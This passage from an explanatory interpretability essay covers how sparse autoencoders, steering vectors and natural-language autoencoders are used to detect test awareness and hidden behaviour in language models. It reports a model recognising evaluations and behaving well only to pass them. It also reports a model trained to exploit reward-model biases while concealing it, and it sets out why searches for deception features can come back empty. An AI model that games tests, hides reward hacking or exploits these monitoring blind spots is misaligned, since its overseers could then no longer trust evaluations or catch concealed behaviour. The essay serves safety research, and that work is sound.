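The researchers also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell in every case, though some differences were within the noise. This result is consistent with the method tracking either awareness or format, since the rewriting changed both. In another test, they kept the prompts fixed and steered the model towards or away from test awareness. Measured awareness moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations, which makes prompt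 format a less likely explanation. But the steering vector came from prompts about testing, so the verbaliser may just have been describing the vector they added.

The descriptions also contain many false details, and their broad themes are more reliable than their specific claims. They can miss brief signals too. On an evaluation that tests whether the model will resort to blackmail, the method detected awareness less often than the model's responses openly expressed it, probably because those statements took up a small part of a long response. If 20 tokens in a 3,000-token response reveal awareness, a random sample of 50 tokens has about a 28% chance of including at least one of them.

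SAEs also remain in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a typical procedure in which researchers search transcripts with worrying behaviour for important active features, such as those for distress or test awareness, and can then use them to monitor other transcripts. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many related to grammar or particular words. For Opus 4.6, the team used contrastive prompts to isolate relevant groups of features. It has since experimented with the turn-averaged SAEs of Der and colleagues, which also have no contrastive loss.

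Simple contrast pairs can be enough to find safety-relevant features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% misalignment rate on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising the tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a case where the approach that worked was subtracting the difference in activations between just two prompts. These vectors can contain confounds, as the formality example showed, but they are computed without a contrastive loss over documents.

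### When a search finds no feature

The most dangerous mistake would be to conclude that a model doesn't deceive because a search of the dictionary found no deception feature. The search can also fail because the relevant activations are at another layer, or because the training text contains too few examples for the SAE to learn the feature. The dictionary may spread the property over several features or include it under a misleading label, and the test prompts may never trigger the behaviour. A contrastive loss adds the risk that a property that appears only briefly ends up in the low-level group while the researcher looks only at the high-level group. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that people who monitor safety may care more about the meaning of a model's output than about its syntax, which could encourage researchers to search only the high-level group.

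The altered version of Claude Haiku 3.5 is a clear example of a missing feature. The model had learned about its biases from invented documents describing 52 supposed preferences of reward models. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder on general text that didn't include the invented documents, then asked AI agents to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour.

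The SAE yielded features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea that reward models have biases to exploit. Access to the SAE did not reliably help the agents find the root cause. With the natural language autoencoder, agents could find it even without the model's training data. The SAE had no contrastive term, so such a term can't explain the gap. According to the paper, agents in earlier work had succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the altered model, which suggests that the choice of training text was the problem.

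A natural language autoencoder that the team trained at a later layer often described particular biases but never mentioned reward models. A researcher who used only that layer could have concluded that the model's biases had no common cause.

An empty search should reassure us more if the search usually finds the behaviour when it is present. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and our search never raises a false alarm. If the search would find the behaviour 90% of the time, an empty result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would find it only 30% of the time, an empty result lowers the chance only to about 7%.

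Researchers can estimate this success rate by training known behaviours into copies of a model and checking how many the search finds. The planted behaviours need to be about as rare, as long-lasting and as closely tied to a subject as the one under investigation, because a T-SAE that reliably finds a false persona lasting a whole conversation may still miss a lie that occupies a single token.
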